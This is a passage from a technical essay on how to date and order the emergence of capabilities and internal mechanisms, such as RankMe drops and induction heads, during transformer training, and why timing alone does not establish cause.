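The paper also tests whether composite tasks emerge after the simple tasks they are made from. In 54 of 76 cases the composite emerged no earlier than either part, in 19 it emerged before one part, and in 3 it emerged before both. If the three tasks emerged in random order without ties, each outcome would occur a third of the time. Composites therefore tend to come last, although the rule counts ties as support for that order.

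Simple arithmetic would produce much of this pattern. Suppose that accuracy on each of two parts follows the invented curve from 0 to 1, with midpoint 1,200 and slope 4. Suppose also that success on one part is independent of success on the other, and that the model gets the composite right whenever it gets both parts right. Each part reaches 80 percent at step 1,697, but the composite reaches 80 percent at step 2,047, when each part is at 89 percent. The composite comes 21 percent later, although the model has learned no new skill in between. This order is evidence that the model builds on earlier skills only if the delay is longer than the parts' accuracies predict.

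### An internal change that always comes first

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, asks whether a change inside the model precedes a capability. The experiments use six sizes of transformer, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, which learn eight tasks such as sorting and addition at three levels of difficulty. Most sizes have more than 200 checkpoints. The internal measure is RankMe, the effective number of dimensions in which the hidden states vary:

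$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \ln \bar\sigma_i\Big)$$

Here the σ̄ᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of hidden states, scaled to sum to one. They measure how much the states vary in each direction. If the states vary equally in *r* directions, RankMe is *r*. RankMe dropped within the first 200 to 1,000 steps in every model and then recovered. Billa counts the low point as a precursor if it comes before the model has held at least 50 percent accuracy for three consecutive checkpoints.

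For addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication at the middle difficulty, the low point came first in all 54 combinations of task, size and seed. When Billa dated the same kinds of task by the log-probability of the correct answer instead, the result depended on the threshold. The table gives the share of cases in which the low point came first:

| Parameters | 25% of the rise in log-probability | 50% | 75% | 90% | Accuracy of 50% |
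| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 405,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 0% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25.2 million | 0% | 33% | 89% | 100% | 89% |
| 85 million | 0% | 22% | 78% | 100% | 89% |

The capability always comes before the internal change if it is dated at a quarter of its rise, and always after if it is dated at nine tenths. Billa prefers accuracy because the models still get at most 15 percent of answers right when the log-probability is halfway through its rise. That is a good reason to reserve the word "capability" for later thresholds, but the correct answers were already becoming more probable before the internal measure reached its low point.

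A bigger problem with the perfect score is that Billa classified tasks as hard partly because models acquire them late, after the early drop in RankMe, so almost any event in the first thousand steps would precede them. The end of learning-rate warm-up, at step 1,000, would also get a perfect score, because in the main run of every size the model acquired no hard task of middle difficulty before step 2,600.

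A better test is whether the change also occurs when no lasting capability follows, and in the Pythia models it does. In both the 410-million and the 2.8-billion-parameter model, RankMe on a logical deduction task was lowest at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. The larger model then reached 24 percent accuracy at step 50,000 and 50 percent by the end of training, while the smaller one peaked at 28 percent and fell back to 4 percent.

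RankMe was also of little use for predicting which capability would appear next. It separated easy tasks from hard ones in 93 percent of comparisons, but its predictions within each group were close to chance.

### Lead and lag in a single run

Some researchers skip the midpoints and test whether changes in one curve precede changes in the other. They shift one series by a few checkpoints and look for the shift that gives the highest correlation with the other. To get a *p*-value, they may shuffle the checkpoints of one series.

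The shuffle makes the test's *p*-values far too small. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar scores, and shuffling turns a smooth curve into noise. Two smooth, rising curves will have a high correlation at many different shifts even if they are unrelated, but shuffled curves rarely will.

For two series whose neighbouring values have correlations φ_A and φ_B, the effective number of independent checkpoints is roughly

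$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\varphi_A\varphi_B}{1+\varphi_A\varphi_B}$$

If adjacent checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9 within each curve, 45 checkpoints are equivalent to about five independent points. A correlation of 0.75 between the two curves would have a *p*-value of about 3 in a billion with 45 independent points, but about 0.14 with five. For this reason, *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* draws no conclusion about whether retrieval heads or the query weights changed first in OLMo-2. If each curve makes only one transition, a training run provides only one difference between transition dates, however many checkpoints it has.

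### Why order is not cause

One mechanism can reliably appear before another without contributing to it. The first may be easier to learn, or both may depend on something that formed even earlier. Xu found that attention sinks took 10 to 20 times as many tokens to appear as induction heads, but we can't tell from the gap alone whether sinks need induction heads.

In Yin and Steinhardt's models, accuracy on tasks with worked examples began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did. This timing suggests that induction heads were the source of the improvement, but removing heads from the finished models suggests that function-vector heads matter more. Accuracy fell sharply when Yin and Steinhardt removed function-vector heads. When they removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters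 did no worse than when random heads were removed.

Both results could be right, at different points in training. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier, and no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to function vectors. They also consider another explanation, that these heads combine induction with other mechanisms and their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. We can't tell which explanation is right from when the heads appear or by removing them from the finished model. As Barez and colleagues point out, removing an induction head at the end of training shows that the model needs it at that checkpoint, not that its formation caused the capability to develop. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing this by removing induction heads during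 training.

### Intervening during training

In an early experiment of this kind, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024, *What needs to go right for an induction head?*) trained two-layer transformers on a small matching task. The model sees two labelled images of handwritten characters, then one of the characters again, and has to give its label. The loss plateaus for a long time, then drops suddenly as induction heads form.

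Singh and colleagues used a technique they call clamping, in which they fix some of the network's internal activations at chosen values from the start of training and let the rest of the network train as usual. If one part of the circuit delays the others, supplying that part ready-made should make the drop in loss come sooner or change its shape.

- With a perfect previous-token attention pattern supplied, the loss still had a plateau and a sudden drop of similar shape.
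- With the whole contribution of the first layer supplied, the drop took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000.
- With the entire matching operation supplied, so that only copying remained to be learned, the loss fell smoothly from the start.

From these and similar runs, they concluded that three parts interact: the first layer's previous-token step, the matching of the current item to the earlier one, and the copying of the label. Each part is of little use without the others, so in an ordinary run they improve together. Comparing their midpoints might show a tie, or an order unrelated to which part causes the delay. They could also use clamping to explain why the delay changes with the data. More characters slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, and more labels did the reverse.

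The order in which heads appear also depended on what else was in the network. One head was the second to emerge when all eight second-layer heads trained together, but the third slowest when each trained alone. (These single-head runs all started from the same initial weights, so another seed might give different ranks.)

More recent work restricts training in other ways. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) summarizes a small transformer by 19 quantities, three of which together form an induction head. When only those three were trained, the head still emerged, slightly sooner than in unrestricted training. The induction head therefore doesn't need the other 16, even if some of them change earlier in a normal run. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) studies in-context learning that requires more than copying, and masks part of the loss to suppress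 induction-style copying throughout training. This is close to the experiment Yin and Steinhardt proposed, but it changes what the model is trained to predict as well as which heads form.

Such side effects are the main difficulty with interventions. A change that delays A may delay B because it slows all learning. Researchers can check for this by making a comparable change to an unrelated part of the network, and by dating a third capability that shouldn't depend on A. If B is late and the third capability is on time, a general slowdown is unlikely to explain B's delay. Researchers can run each seed with and without the intervention, take the difference in B's log midpoint, and apply the same sign-flip test as before.

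Interventions need several seeds, just as observation does. Billa froze one layer of the smallest model for the first 1,000 steps. With one seed, freezing the output layer delayed the hardest addition task by 14,000 steps and freezing the input layer made it appear 8,000 steps sooner, which suggested that the output layer has to change first. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed addition, and Billa concluded that the experiment gave no reliable causal evidence.
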